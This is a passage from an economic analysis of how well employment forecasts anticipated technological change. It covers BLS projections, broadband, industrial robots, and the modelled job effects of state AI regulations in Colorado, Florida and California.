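The bureau expected more business travel and higher incomes to create work for travel agents. Both happened, but travelers began booking online. Alpert and Auyer looked for the source of such errors by recalculating the projections with some of the actual figures. With the actual staffing patterns and the bureau's projected industry totals, the error for travel agents would have fallen from 64% to 0.4%. Staffing patterns were the main source of error for 54% of occupations and industry totals for 21%, while the two contributed about equally for the rest. Wrong guesses about technology were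 also a large source of error in the USAGE test.

Few people could have foreseen online booking in 1988. But Expedia and Travelocity both opened in 1996, and in 1997 the bureau still projected that the number of travel agents would grow by 24%.

The bureau also overestimated how much some technologies would limit employment. It expected bar code readers to hold back the number of cashiers, which grew by 42% instead of the projected 13%. It expected automation to reduce the number of hand packers, which grew by 61%. Total employment grew only about six percentage points more than the bureau had expected, so faster overall growth doesn't explain most of these errors. *Evaluating the 1995 occupational employment projections* (Veneri, 1997) reports that in an earlier round, the bureau had expected office computers to slow clerical employment, but several large clerical occupations grew faster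 than projected.

The 1988 and 1996 projections of employment for data entry keyers, hand packers and secretaries were in opposite directions, and both were wrong. For each occupation, the 1996 projection was in the same direction as the change in employment from 1988 to 2000. One would expect this from a method that extends recent trends, although the new classification may explain some of the reversals.

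Jobs that a technology creates were hard to forecast too. The bureau expected the number of computer repairers to grow by 61% between 1988 and 2000 as offices bought more machines, but it grew by 14% because the machines broke down less often. The bureau also expected the number of desktop publishers to grow by 74% between 1996 and 2006, but it grew by 5%. Forecasts of jobs maintaining or supervising AI systems could go wrong in the same way if the systems come to need less attention.

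### Better than a simple rule, but not by much

*Evaluating BLS Projections* (Stekler and Thomas, 2005) found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2000 were in most cases about as accurate as simple extrapolation. Later projections did somewhat better. Wyatt reports that the industry projections for 1996 to 2006 had an average error of 24.7%, compared with 26.8% for a rule that extended each industry's past growth. For manufacturing, which used most of the industrial robots, that rule was slightly more accurate on average in the BLS evaluations for 2006, 2008 and 2010.

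BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, the latest check, covers 2014 to 2024. It adds up the errors in each occupation's share of employment, which total 19.6 percentage points for the bureau's projections and 21.1 for a rule that leaves every share unchanged. Each misplaced job counts twice, once in the occupation with too many jobs and once in the one with too few, so the bureau put about 9.8% of jobs in the wrong occupation and the simple rule put about 10.6% there. Changes in industries and technology moved about a tenth of all jobs over the decade, and the bureau's research anticipated only a small part of that movement.

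It did better for office and administrative support, the group most exposed to software, where its error was 1.44 percentage points against 2.07 for the simple rule. It was less successful at identifying which occupations would grow faster than the economy, getting this right 57% of the time for 2002–12, 58% for 2004–14 and 52% for 2008–18.

Errors in the totals mostly had other causes. BLS underestimated the 2006 labor force by 2.6 million people, largely because the Census Bureau had underestimated immigration. In its projections from 2014 to 2024, BLS expected 149.1 million nonfarm wage and salary jobs in 2024, but the actual number was 158.6 million, according to its *Industry Projections Evaluation*. It also expected manufacturing employment to fall slightly, but manufacturing employment rose. BLS does not try to forecast recessions or recoveries, and 2014 was still early in the recovery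 from the Great Recession.

### How the bureau treats AI

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the United States would add 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035 (*Employment Projections*, 2026). The projection assumes that productivity and technology will advance at about their historical pace. The bureau warns in its technical note that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster.

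According to the note, assuming that AI raises productivity equally in every industry would increase projected output but leave projected employment unchanged, because the labor force sets the total. Assuming larger gains in some industries would shift projected jobs between industries, but the bureau says it has no data on which to base those differences. Like a CGE model that fixes employment, the projections therefore can't show whether AI will reduce the number of jobs.

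AI does affect the mix of occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects. According to slides by BLS staff, the bureau used exposure scores to choose which occupations to research, then adjusted staffing patterns where it found convincing evidence. In the 2023–33 round, BLS expected AI to save lawyers and paralegals time on document review, and projected growth of 5.2% for lawyers and 1.2% for paralegals. In the newest round, it projects that office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs, or 4.0%, while data centers and related services will add 120,400.

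A year earlier, the BLS projected that office and administrative support would lose 761,900 jobs, or 3.9%. The projection hardly changed after a year of rapid progress in AI because the bureau's policy is to wait for convincing evidence. It has good reason to wait, since its past overestimates of automation show that acting early can be a mistake too. But waiting also led it to miss the decline of travel agents twice.

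The bureau now rates each occupation's exposure to AI from low to very high. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* cautions that the ratings do not forecast job growth or decline. Three of the five sources behind them assess what AI could do in mid-2023 or earlier, so the ratings leave out much of what current systems can do. The other two use records of how people use AI.

State forecasts rely on these judgments. The Arizona Commerce Authority applies the bureau's national changes in staffing patterns to its own industries, and *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon*, from the Oregon Employment Department, adopts the bureau's assumption that change will be gradual. If several states forecast similar effects from AI, that may only be because they started from the same national figures.

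### Broadband

The 2009 stimulus law included $7.2 billion for broadband networks, and analysts used multipliers to estimate the jobs it would create. *Estimating the Economic Impact of the Broadband Stimulus Plan* (Katz and Suter, 2009) forecast that building the networks would create 127,800 jobs over four years, including 37,300 direct jobs, which gives a multiplier of 3.4. *The Digital Road to Recovery* (Atkinson, Castro and Ezell, 2009) estimated that $10 billion of broadband investment would support about 498,000 jobs for a year.

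The second forecast is for more than twice as many jobs per dollar. Most of the difference comes from "network effects", meaning jobs in businesses that would find new uses for faster connections. An input-output table doesn't include these jobs, so the analyst has to add them. Katz and Suter thought there could be from zero to 270,000 of them.

Kolko's *Broadband and Local Growth* (2012) later examined places where broadband expanded between 1999 and 2006. Employment grew faster there, especially in industries that relied on information technology. But neither the share of working-age residents with jobs nor average pay rose, which suggests that population grew along with employment. REMI's migration equations could produce that pattern, whereas a multiplier would count every job as a gain. The study doesn't test the 2009 construction forecasts, which concern a later period and a different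 kind of work.

Averages can also hide opposite effects on different workers. *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, 2015) used the gradual rollout of broadband in Norway and found that broadband improved the pay and job prospects of skilled workers and worsened those of unskilled workers. Forecasts based on the cost of laying cable could not have shown either effect.

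### Industrial robots

Robots are the best-studied case of machines replacing workers. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American commuting zones, groups of counties where people live and work. They estimated each zone's exposure from its earlier mix of industries and the spread of robots through those industries in Europe. Using European figures helped separate advances in robotics from American events, such as a local slump, that might have affected both hiring and robot purchases.

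One more robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's employment rate (the share of its population with a job) by 0.39 percentage points relative to other zones, and lowered wages by 0.77%. A zone with 100,000 workers and an employment rate of 60% has a population of about 167,000. One more robot per thousand workers means 100 more robots there, and 0.39% of the population is 650 people. Each robot therefore eliminates about 6.5 jobs in the zone, including those lost at local shops and suppliers.

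The national effect is smaller than the local one because robots make cars and other goods cheaper for buyers everywhere, a gain that comparisons between zones leave out. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that gain with a model of trade between zones, assuming that robots did their tasks about 30% more cheaply than workers. They found a national decline of 0.2 percentage points in the employment rate and 0.42% in wages, or about 3.3 jobs lost per robot. Quoting the local estimate of 0.39 points as the national effect would nearly double it. The national estimate is also less certain because it depends on the trade model as well as the data.

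Several European studies found no net job loss from robots. Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, studied 17 countries, most of them European, and found that robots raised productivity without significantly reducing total employment, though the share of work done by low-skilled workers fell. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Dauth and colleagues found that robots reduced manufacturing employment in Germany, but that new service jobs made up for the loss. Most manufacturing workers kept a job with their original employer, often doing different tasks, while fewer young people entered manufacturing.

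European studies disagree, however. *The Impact of Industrial Robots on EU Employment and Wages* (Chiacchio, Petropoulos and Pichler, 2018) applied the American method to six countries and found that each additional robot per thousand workers reduced the employment rate by 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points.

### What an older model would have needed to be told

A modeler working in 1990 would probably have entered robots as cheaper machinery. With the symbols used earlier for a single industry, where *s* is labor's share of costs, η the elasticity of demand and σ the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital, the result is

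percentage change in jobs per 1% fall in the cost of capital = (1 − *s*)(η − σ)

If labor makes up 60% of costs and the elasticities of substitution and demand are both 0.5, cheaper machinery leaves employment unchanged. If the elasticity of demand is 2 instead, a 10% fall in the cost of machinery adds 6% to the industry's jobs. The model predicts job losses only if firms replace workers with machines more readily than customers respond to lower prices.

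To reproduce the American estimates, the modeler would have had to move tasks from workers to machines (the displacement effect). That requires knowing how many robots each industry would buy and how many workers each robot would replace. With a Type II multiplier of 2, for instance, an input-output model produces a loss of 6.5 jobs per robot in the zone only if each robot directly eliminates about 3.25 jobs. The national accounts for 1990 contained neither number. The modeler would also have needed to know where the robots would go, since carmakers came to use more than a third of them and the losses fell heavily on places like Detroit.

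The labor closure would have mattered as much. In the American estimates, a zone's employment falls by about 0.65% (0.39 out of 60) and its wages by 0.77%. A model that held either employment or wages fixed would have missed the fall in that variable. The earlier example in which wages respond to unemployment comes closest, with jobs falling by about 0.45% and wages by 0.8%. For Germany, a model that held total employment fixed and moved workers from factories into services would have been roughly right. A modeler in 1990 had no obvious way to know that the two countries would need different closures.

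Comparing a national forecast with actual employment would hardly have shown whether the forecast had accounted for robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo's national estimate implies that robots had reduced employment by about 400,000 jobs by 2007. The bureau's projection for 2000 was off by 7.6 million jobs, so a 400,000-job error would have been too small to distinguish from the other errors.

### How fast each technology spread

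Robots spread slowly. Acemoglu and Restrepo measured a rise in the United States from about 0.4 robots per thousand workers in 1993 to 1.4 in 2007. Home broadband spread faster. Pew Research Center surveys found that the share of American adults with a connection rose from a few percent in 2000 to 63% in 2009.

Generative AI has spread faster still. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached about 20% two years after it opened to general commercial use. But many people used AI only occasionally, and it assisted with 1% to 5% of all working hours. The hours of AI-assisted work matter more for employment than the number of users, which can rise long before employers reorganize work.

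Models that tie adoption to investment may therefore underestimate how quickly firms adopt AI. In the earlier REMI example, firms closed 5% of the remaining gap between their current and desired use of labor each year, so closing half of it takes between 13 and 14 years. That pace is plausible for robots, which a factory has to buy, install and build a production line around, but an office can start using AI on the computers it already has.

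The bureau's best argument for gradual change is that occupations combine many tasks, and employers take time to rearrange them. But in its own data, the number of word processors and typists fell quickly, by about 12% a year between 1996 and 2006, allowing for some distortion from the new classification. TechInformed reports that the bureau now expects a further fall of 34% by 2035, which is about 4% a year.

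## What do the job forecasts for AI regulation rest on?

Four studies have estimated how AI laws would affect U.S. employment. Nobody had measured what such a law costs businesses, so the analysts had to estimate or assume the cost before they could use a model to forecast the effect on jobs.

Each study also came from an organization with a position on the law. Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025) wrote *Unintended Costs*, on Colorado, for the Common Sense Institute, which calls itself nonpartisan and "a leading voice for free enterprise". Longe wrote *The $38 Billion Mistake*, on Florida, for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank that wants a federal framework instead of state rules. Crenshaw and Richards extended the Colorado study to the whole country for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that also wants a federal standard. Behnke and colleagues assessed California's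 rules for the state's privacy agency, which had written them.

| | Sponsor | Model | What the analysts entered | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado | Common Sense Institute | REMI | Production costs 1% higher in six sectors | 40,000 fewer jobs in 2030 |
| United States | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | REMI | Small firms' AI investment 0.17% lower, or productivity 1% lower | 92,000 fewer jobs, or up to 713,000 |
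| Florida | James Madison Institute | OG-USA | Productivity 1% lower, with an additional loss that is largest for high earners | 54,000 fewer jobs on average, 2026–35 |
| California | California Privacy Protection Agency | BEAR | Compliance costs, less savings from avoided cybercrime | 126,000 fewer jobs in 2030, 241,000 more in 2036 |

### What a 1% cost increase means

Young and colleagues modeled each of the six Colorado sectors separately. They forecast that higher costs would lead to the loss of about 13,300 jobs in 2030 through health care, 11,000 through real estate, 10,000 through finance, and 5,000 through insurance, education and legal services combined. The total of about 39,300 is the source of the 40,000 figure.

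Young and colleagues call the 1% "highly conservative", but it applies to everything a sector spends. A hospital with yearly costs of $500 million would have to spend another $5 million a year, enough for 33 compliance staff at $150,000 each. They also say that the act would leave most job tasks unaffected. Some of the tasks they list as affected, such as a teacher's use of computers and audio-visual equipment, are hard to connect with consequential decisions.

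Their report also uses a better-documented cost to estimate the act's effect on hiring, firing, promotion and other personnel decisions. According to the research firm Gartner, companies spend an average of $2,810 per employee each year on human resources, and 8.4% of that, about $236, goes to technology. Young and colleagues assumed that the act would raise this technology spending by 5% to 10%. At 10%, the cost is about $24 per worker and $99.4 million for the state. With that cost, REMI forecast 1,290 fewer jobs in 2026 and 1,480 fewer in 2030.

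The 10% in this estimate is also a guess. Young and colleagues took it from Eloundou and colleagues' estimate of the share of tasks that are exposed, which doesn't measure how much a law would raise spending on software.

The human resources estimate implies about 15 lost jobs for each $1 million of yearly cost, which gives a rough check on the larger estimate. At that ratio, a loss of 40,000 jobs would require costs of about $2.7 billion a year, 27 times the human resources cost. The check is rough because the two estimates cover different mixes of industries, and some industries lose more jobs per dollar than others.

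California's figures suggest that $2.7 billion is far more than the paperwork would cost. The California Privacy Protection Agency estimated that its final rules on automated decisions and risk assessments would cost businesses $1.07 billion over ten years, or about $107 million a year. California's rules on automated decisions are narrower than the Colorado act, since they cover only technology that replaces or largely replaces human judgment, and business groups say the agency's estimates are too low. But even if the true cost were ten times the agency's estimate, the $2.7 billion assumed for Colorado would still be more than twice as large, for an economy roughly one-seventh the size of California's.

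Young and colleagues could reply that the 1% covers more than paperwork, because they also expected the act to slow the adoption of AI and make companies rely more on manual work. Most of the $2.7 billion would then have to be lost productivity. That is a plausible reason for a larger cost, but also a reason not to enter the cost the way they did.

### Why REMI first adds jobs when productivity falls

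Lost productivity, unlike a higher production cost, means that each unit of output takes more work. Young and colleagues also modeled a 1% productivity loss across Colorado. In that forecast, employment rose in the early years and fell later.

In these job forecasts, firms need more workers at first to keep up their output, but gradually move production and investment elsewhere as the state becomes less competitive.

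The insurance industry from the earlier REMI example shows how a job gain can turn into a loss. It has 50,000 employees, and its sales eventually fall by about 1.4% for each 1% rise in its costs. Suppose that labor makes up 60% of those costs and a law makes every worker 1% less productive, so costs rise by 0.6%. In the first year, customers respond to only half of that increase. Sales fall by 0.4%, but firms need 1% more workers per policy, so the industry gains about 300 jobs. Later, customers respond to the full increase and sales are down by 0.8%. By then, firms have replaced some labor with equipment and need only 0.6% more workers per policy, so the industry has about 100 fewer jobs than it would have had without the law.

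| How the analyst enters the law | Change in jobs, first year | Change in jobs, long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each worker produces 1% less | +290 | −110 |
| Production costs rise by 0.6% | −200 | −410 |

Both versions raise the industry's costs by the same amount. The table leaves out suppliers and household spending, so the full model would give different totals.

Neither version is obviously right. If the act mainly made banks pay for outside audits, the cost version would describe the banks well but miss the auditors' additional work. If half of the $2.7 billion paid for compliance staff in Colorado at $150,000 each, it would create 9,000 jobs, none of which would appear in a forecast that only raises production costs. If the act mainly stopped banks from automating loan decisions, the productivity version would be closer, and the state would have more jobs for a while. Those jobs would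 come from doing the work less efficiently, so a rise in employment isn't necessarily a benefit.

### Who would have paid

The cost increase in REMI applied only to Colorado's own industries. But the act covered companies that did business in Colorado, wherever they were based, and it protected Colorado residents. A Texas bank that used AI to judge loan applications from Denver would have had the same duties as a Denver bank. The act would not have covered most of a Denver bank's decisions about Texans.

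In the insurance example, lost market share causes the entire fall in sales. That loss largely disappears if out-of-state insurers face the same cost when they sell in Colorado and Colorado insurers avoid it when they sell elsewhere. Colorado companies would still have been at some disadvantage, because a small Denver lender would probably run one system for all its customers, and a local company has fewer sales elsewhere over which to spread the cost. But the disadvantage would have been smaller than the model assumed.

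A law that raises costs for outside firms can even help local ones. On a related point, Genest and Williams (2024) argue in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA* that some out-of-state companies would leave the California market to avoid the cost, which would give consumers fewer choices and higher prices. Some of those consumers' spending would then move to companies in California.

In one of the Colorado results, output rises in 2026 when the cost increase falls on insurance. Young and colleagues attribute this to companies buying more coverage to comply with the act, but they describe entering only a production cost increase, which does not include those purchases. The rise probably comes from how the model responds to costs in the first year.

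### Borrowing from Europe's privacy law

Young and colleagues used evidence from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, in their forecast for companies that develop AI. They cite a 2018 study by Jia, Jin and Wagman, which found that venture capital investment in Europe fell relative to the United States after the law took effect.

The smallest estimate, 328 fewer jobs in 2030, starts from REMI's projection that state GDP will grow by about $28 billion in 2026. Young and colleagues assumed $10,426 of venture capital for each $1 million of GDP, so that growth would bring $292 million of additional investment. They reduced this by 17%, the smallest effect they took from the European study, and entered the resulting loss of about $50 million into REMI's model. Using a 39.6% reduction instead, which is the fall in average deal size, raises the estimate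 to 764 fewer jobs.

The 17% fall should probably have applied to all venture capital, since the European study compared total investment before and after the law. Colorado's GDP is roughly $550 billion, so venture capital would be about $5.7 billion at the same ratio, and a 17% fall would be nearly $1 billion, about 20 times the amount they entered for 2026. If the European evidence applies to Colorado, their minimum is too low.

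The largest estimate, a loss of 30,359 jobs in 2030, has the opposite problem. Young and colleagues rounded the fall in deal size to 40% and applied it to the technology sector's entire contribution to economic growth. Because the sector produces about a fifth of the state's GDP, this would remove about $2.2 billion of growth in 2026 alone. But the sector includes established companies that pay for expansion from their own revenue, and smaller start-up deals are no evidence that those companies would grow 40% more slowly.

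A privacy law is also probably a poor guide to Colorado's act. GDPR governs nearly all handling of personal data across the European Union, while the Colorado act concerned AI used for consequential decisions. Young and colleagues themselves say the act did not cover film recommendations, spam filters or spell checkers, so investors in a spell-checker company would have had little reason to leave.

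Young and colleagues also extended the short-run effect of GDPR to 2030 without evidence on whether it would shrink or grow. GDPR took effect in May 2018 and the study appeared the same year, so it could measure only the first few months. Investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would enforce the law, and some of the money would then have come back. Or the early fall may have led to fewer companies later, which would make the long-run loss larger.

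Young and colleagues also cite research finding that GDPR halved the number of new mobile apps. This supports their general claim that compliance can discourage small developers, but it doesn't help in choosing between the forecasts of 328 and 30,359 jobs.

### How Colorado became the nation

Crenshaw and Richards do not explain how they arrived at the 0.17% cut in small businesses' AI investment in the first of their two national scenarios. The cut is also hard to reconcile with the scenario's loss of 92,000 jobs. At 15 jobs per $1 million, the ratio from the Colorado human resources estimate, losing 92,000 jobs would mean about $6 billion in lost spending. That is 0.17% of about $3.6 trillion, which is close to what American businesses of all sizes invest in everything in a year. Small businesses' spending on AI can be only a fraction of that. The 0.17% may apply to a much broader measure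 of investment, or the model may include large productivity effects that the article does not mention.

The second scenario, with the 1% fall in productivity, also shows a loss of $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030. In their national study, Crenshaw and Richards write that the Common Sense Institute "projects" the 1% decline. But Young and colleagues took it from Longe's study of Florida, which they describe as based "solely on an empirical assumption", and modeled what would happen if the same decline occurred in Colorado.

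The GDP figure doesn't fit a general loss of productivity either. American GDP is about $30 trillion, so a 1% drop in productivity at every business would reduce output by about $300 billion even if nobody lost a job. A loss of $53.7 billion suggests that the 1% drop was applied to only part of the economy, but the article does not identify which part.

Crenshaw and Richards present these results as the cost of a "patchwork" of state laws and argue for a single federal standard. But they modeled one set of requirements applied everywhere, which is itself a single standard. Their results might be an argument against strict rules, but estimating the cost of a patchwork would require comparing 50 different laws with one similarly strict law. The difference would depend on how much companies spend on tracking the variations.

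The same inputs could produce a forecast for federal preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state ones. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill, though the final law did not include it. An analyst who believed that state laws lower productivity by 1% could reverse the sign and, with no new evidence, forecast that a moratorium would save hundreds of thousands of jobs. The forecast would need a baseline for which state laws would otherwise pass, and Colorado's reversal shows how quickly such a baseline can become wrong.

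### Florida's 1% and what "jobs" means there

Longe modeled strict AI rules in Florida, in other states or in both, rather than a particular bill. The study assumes that these rules would make businesses 1% less efficient and individual workers less productive, with the largest productivity losses among high earners, such as lawyers and financial analysts, because they gain the most from AI.

Whether 1% is a large loss depends on how much AI would otherwise contribute. Acemoglu estimates that AI would add 0.7% over ten years, so a 1% loss would exceed the entire gain. Aghion and Bunel estimate a gain of 6.8%, so the loss would be about a seventh of it. In Longe's results, nearly the whole effect on GDP occurs in 2026, but businesses would lose the gains from AI only as fast as they would have adopted it.

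| Difference from the baseline | 2026 | 2030 | 2035 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Florida's GDP | −1.90% | −1.92% | −1.98% |
| Average wage | −1.28% | −1.43% | −1.58% |
| Employment | −0.63% | −0.50% | −0.41% |
| Employment, number of workers | −64,100 | −53,700 | −47,500 |

Longe describes the average of the last row as a loss of 54,000 jobs every year, and elsewhere as 54,000 fewer new jobs each year. At that rate, Florida would be 540,000 jobs short after a decade. The table instead shows a gap that starts at 64,100 and shrinks to 47,500, so after 2026 employment grows slightly faster with the rules than without them. Longe makes the same mistake with wages, warning that a 1.4% annual decline would compound. That would leave pay about 13% lower after ten years, but the table shows a gap of less than 1.6%.

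OG-USA is an open-source general equilibrium model of the United States that economists use mainly to study federal taxes and spending. It follows overlapping generations of people who choose how much to save and how many hours to work. As in other full-employment models, nobody is unemployed, and employment falls because lower pay makes work less attractive. Longe describes employers laying off workers who then spend less at restaurants and shops, but a model of this kind has no layoffs.

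Some of the 54,000 may not even be a fall in hours. If capital receives about 35% of income, the results for 2026 break down as follows:

1.0 (lost efficiency) + 0.35 × 1.37 (less capital) + 0.65 × 0.63 (less labor) ≈ 1.9

This matches the 1.90% fall in GDP, leaving almost none of the fall to be explained by the assumption that individual workers become less productive. Either the assumed productivity loss is tiny, or the model already counts it as lost labor, so that a lawyer who works the same hours but produces less is counted as a fraction of a lost worker. The second explanation fits how models like OG-USA usually measure labor. If it is correct, part of the forecast job loss consists of people who are still working.

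Longe says actual losses could exceed the forecast, partly because skilled workers and companies may leave for other states. This is a fair point about the model, since competition between states is the strongest reason to expect a state law to reduce local employment. REMI is better suited than OG-USA to estimating the effects of that competition.

### California's costs

Behnke and colleagues estimated the cost of complying from the number of businesses, the hours each would need, and hourly pay, which makes their Californian study the easiest to check. The rules cover much more than AI, and most of the cost comes from cybersecurity audits.

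| Part of the rules | First-year cost, 2024 draft ($ million) | Ten-year cost, final rules ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity audits | 2,100 | 3,438 |
| Automated decisions | 800 | 448 |
| Risk assessments | 200 | 621 |
| Updates to existing privacy rules | 400 | 328 |
| Total | 3,500 | 4,835 |

The draft assessment forecast that California would lose 98,000 jobs in 2027. If job losses were proportional to cost, the rules on automated decisions would account for about 22,000 of them. Audits would account for most of the total, so the full figure overstates the effect of AI regulation.

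In the BEAR model, a $3.5 billion cost reduces investment by $31 billion. Behnke and colleagues explain that companies invest according to their profits, which the new costs reduce. The resulting loss is about 28 jobs per $1 million of cost, nearly twice the ratio in the Colorado human resources estimate. The researchers describe the first year as by far the worst, but employment keeps falling relative to the baseline until 2030, when it is 126,000 jobs lower.

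The California Department of Finance (2024) generally agreed with the assessment's method but asked for an explanation of the investment results. The assessment forecasts that investment will be 5.5% lower in 2027, a drop Behnke and colleagues had called small, and nearly 36% higher by 2036. The department also questioned the tax figures. In the assessment, the change in output is about 10 times the change in tax revenue until 2031, and the ratio then rises to 46. Between 2017 and 2023, California's output was about 16 times the state's tax revenue. The department asked for job effects by industry as well, because the rules would mostly affect the information industry and professional services, which have about a tenth of the state's jobs.

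### How cybercrime creates 241,000 jobs

The later job gain comes from crimes that the rules would prevent. Behnke and colleagues expected audits and risk assessments to reduce seven types of cybercrime, including ransomware, identity theft and business email fraud. They calculated the savings for each year as

avoided losses = losses reported to the FBI ÷ 0.20 × 0.126

They projected that reported losses would be $105.2 billion in 2036, which gives savings of $66.3 billion. Companies and households would spend these savings. Behnke and colleagues estimate that about half of the money would go to services, which employ many people per dollar spent, so the additional jobs would outnumber those lost to compliance costs.

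The assessment divides by 0.20 to account for crimes that victims don't report. The 0.20 comes from an FBI finding that about 20% of one ransomware group's victims had contacted law enforcement. Genest and Williams, consultants who reviewed the assessment for the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), point out that ransomware made up only 1% of the reported losses in 2023. The 20% is also a share of victims, not of dollars lost, and victims may be more likely to report large losses.

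The 12.6% comes from an IBM survey in which data breaches cost an average of $5.05 million at organizations that often failed to comply with existing rules, about $560,000 above the overall average. This comparison doesn't measure what happens when a company starts doing audits. Companies that often break the rules may also have older systems or less competent managers, and an audit might not change either.

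The most serious problem is how Behnke and colleagues projected reported losses. They divided the total percentage growth between 2016 and 2023 by the number of years, then compounded the result. Reported losses from corporate data breaches rose 529% over that period, to about 6.3 times their 2016 level. Dividing 529% by eight gives 66% a year, but losses growing at that rate for seven years would end up 35 times as large. The rate that reproduces the actual increase is 30% a year.

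Genest and Williams correctly revise the rates for all seven crimes, which lowers projected reported losses in 2036 from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion. The original projection also implies total losses, including unreported ones, of more than $500 billion a year by 2036. Genest and Williams say this is about as much as California's business and professional services sector now produces. Companies facing losses on that scale would spend heavily on security even without the rules.

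With this correction and the other assumptions unchanged, savings in 2036 would be about $5.8 billion, still well above the average yearly cost of about $1.1 billion. If the adjustment for unreported crime were also removed, savings would be about $1.2 billion, roughly equal to the cost. But the forecast of 241,000 additional jobs depends on savings of around $66 billion. With less than a tenth of that, the job gain would be much smaller, and it might not appear by 2036 because the modeled economy would still be recovering from years of lower investment.

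### What the agency changed

In 2025, the agency narrowed the rules, halved its estimate of their ten-year cost and revised its other figures. Based on its own expertise, it now expected the rules on automated decisions to cover 10% of the 52,326 businesses in its analysis.

The revised job figures are hard to reconcile with the revised costs. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* forecasts 92,000 fewer jobs in 2028 and 358,000 more in 2037. The agency says that costs will fall by 52% in the second year and be 81% lower by the tenth. If they never drop below the tenth-year level, the first-year cost is at most about $1.6 billion, less than half the earlier estimate of $3.5 billion. But the forecast first-year job loss shrank only from 98,000 to 92,000.

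Savings in the tenth year rose from $66.3 billion to $111 billion, partly because the period now ends a year later. At the corrected growth rates, the same formula gives about $7 billion for 2037, so the agency evidently did not adopt the correction. Its forecast of 358,000 additional jobs therefore appears to rest on the same error as the earlier forecast, compounded for another year.

### The opposite criticism

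Genest and Williams also argue that the agency underestimated costs. Its hourly rates leave out benefits such as health insurance and pensions, which would add about 30%, or more than $1 billion in the first year. The agency also left out the cost of handling consumers who opt out of automated decisions. A lender, for example, would need staff to judge those applications by hand alongside its automated process.

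This is a reasonable objection, and it would matter more for an AI law than the one-time cost of adding a notice to a website. But it is an odd basis for forecasting fewer jobs, because lenders would need people to judge applications by hand. As in the REMI productivity example, the law could raise employment at lenders at first and reduce it later as higher costs drive customers away.

Genest and Williams also compare the rules with the possible gains from AI. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could raise global GDP by 7%. In California that would be about $400 billion a year by 2036, so rules that blocked even a small fraction of it could cost tens of billions. The calculation is correct, but Genest and Williams offer no evidence for the size of the fraction. It is a guess about how far a law would slow adoption, like the 1% in Colorado and Florida.

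CalChamber Alert's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* summarizes Genest and Williams's work and adds that the job losses would be at least double the agency's estimate. Doubling the job losses would require roughly double the cost, but including the missing benefits raises the cost by only 30%. Genest and Williams suggest that including out-of-state companies could add several billion dollars more, but those companies' costs don't reduce employment in California in the same way.

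CalChamber also used the agency's model selectively. Its campaign page, *California Privacy Protection Agency's Overreach Will Drive Up Costs & Stifle Innovation*, presents the forecast of 126,000 job losses by 2030 as the agency's own prediction, while CalChamber's consultants dismissed the gains from the same model run as unreliable. This is partly justified, because the cybercrime error affects the gains far more than the losses. But the losses depend on the investment response that the Department of Finance questioned.

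Crenshaw and Richards stretch the Californian figures further. They cite a compliance cost of nearly $16,000 a year for small businesses and warn that the 29.2 million small businesses outside the state face significant costs to sell there. In their example, a local coffee shop would hesitate to use AI to expand across state lines. The rules apply only to companies that have more than about $28 million in revenue, handle the personal data of at least 100,000 people or households, or earn half their revenue from selling or sharing such data. Few coffee shops would meet any of these conditions. The agency estimated that between 6,915 and 27,659 small businesses in California met one of them.

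### Benefits that nobody counted

The main purpose of these AI rules is to prevent unfair or mistaken decisions about loans, jobs, housing and medical care, but none of the four studies quantifies this benefit. Young and colleagues say they generally left out effects on consumers. Behnke and colleagues discuss discrimination at length but found no data to quantify the benefits of the rules on automated decisions.

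This omission matters less for forecasting jobs than for judging whether a law is worthwhile. If an employer's software wrongly rejects a qualified applicant, someone else usually gets the job, so correcting the mistake changes who works more than how many people work. The total could change somewhat, for example if fairer lending let more people start businesses, but the effect would be hard to estimate and probably small. A study that finds job losses and counts no benefits may therefore have a reasonable jobs figure and still be a poor guide to whether the legislature should pass the law.

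### What became of the laws

Colorado replaced its AI act before it took effect, so nobody can test the forecast of 40,000 jobs. The national forecast can't be tested either, because it assumed that the act's original requirements applied everywhere, nor can Longe's, because it wasn't for a specific law.

California's rules took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology, and Insurance Regulations*. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must comply with the requirements for that technology by January 2027, and the audit requirements phase in over three years. The forecast loss of 92,000 jobs in 2028 would be hard to detect among the other influences on hiring in California.

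The inputs will be easier to check. Businesses must certify to the agency that they have completed their audits and risk assessments, and Behnke and colleagues expected 25,167 of them to certify audits under the original draft. If far fewer do, or if an audit takes half the expected hours, the agency's cost estimate was too high, regardless of what happens to employment.

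## What do models of AI adoption forecast, and what do employment data show so far?

All four forecasts for AI laws depended on a cost or productivity loss that nobody had measured. Forecasts of AI adoption likewise depend on gains from AI that nobody has measured, but some economists have replaced a single guess at those gains with ratings of what AI could do in each occupation. The most detailed work comes from Australia, where economists at the Centre of Policy Studies (CoPS) have put such ratings into two CGE models. An Australian government department has since checked whether employment is growing more slowly in the occupations with the highest ratings.

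### Projections to 2050 for Jobs and Skills Australia

The earlier projections come from Jobs and Skills Australia's *Our Gen AI Transition* (2025). The agency, which advises the Australian government on workforce needs, produced them with CoPS, using a model of 124 industries and 97 occupations. The baseline is the agency's ordinary employment projections, which leave out generative AI.

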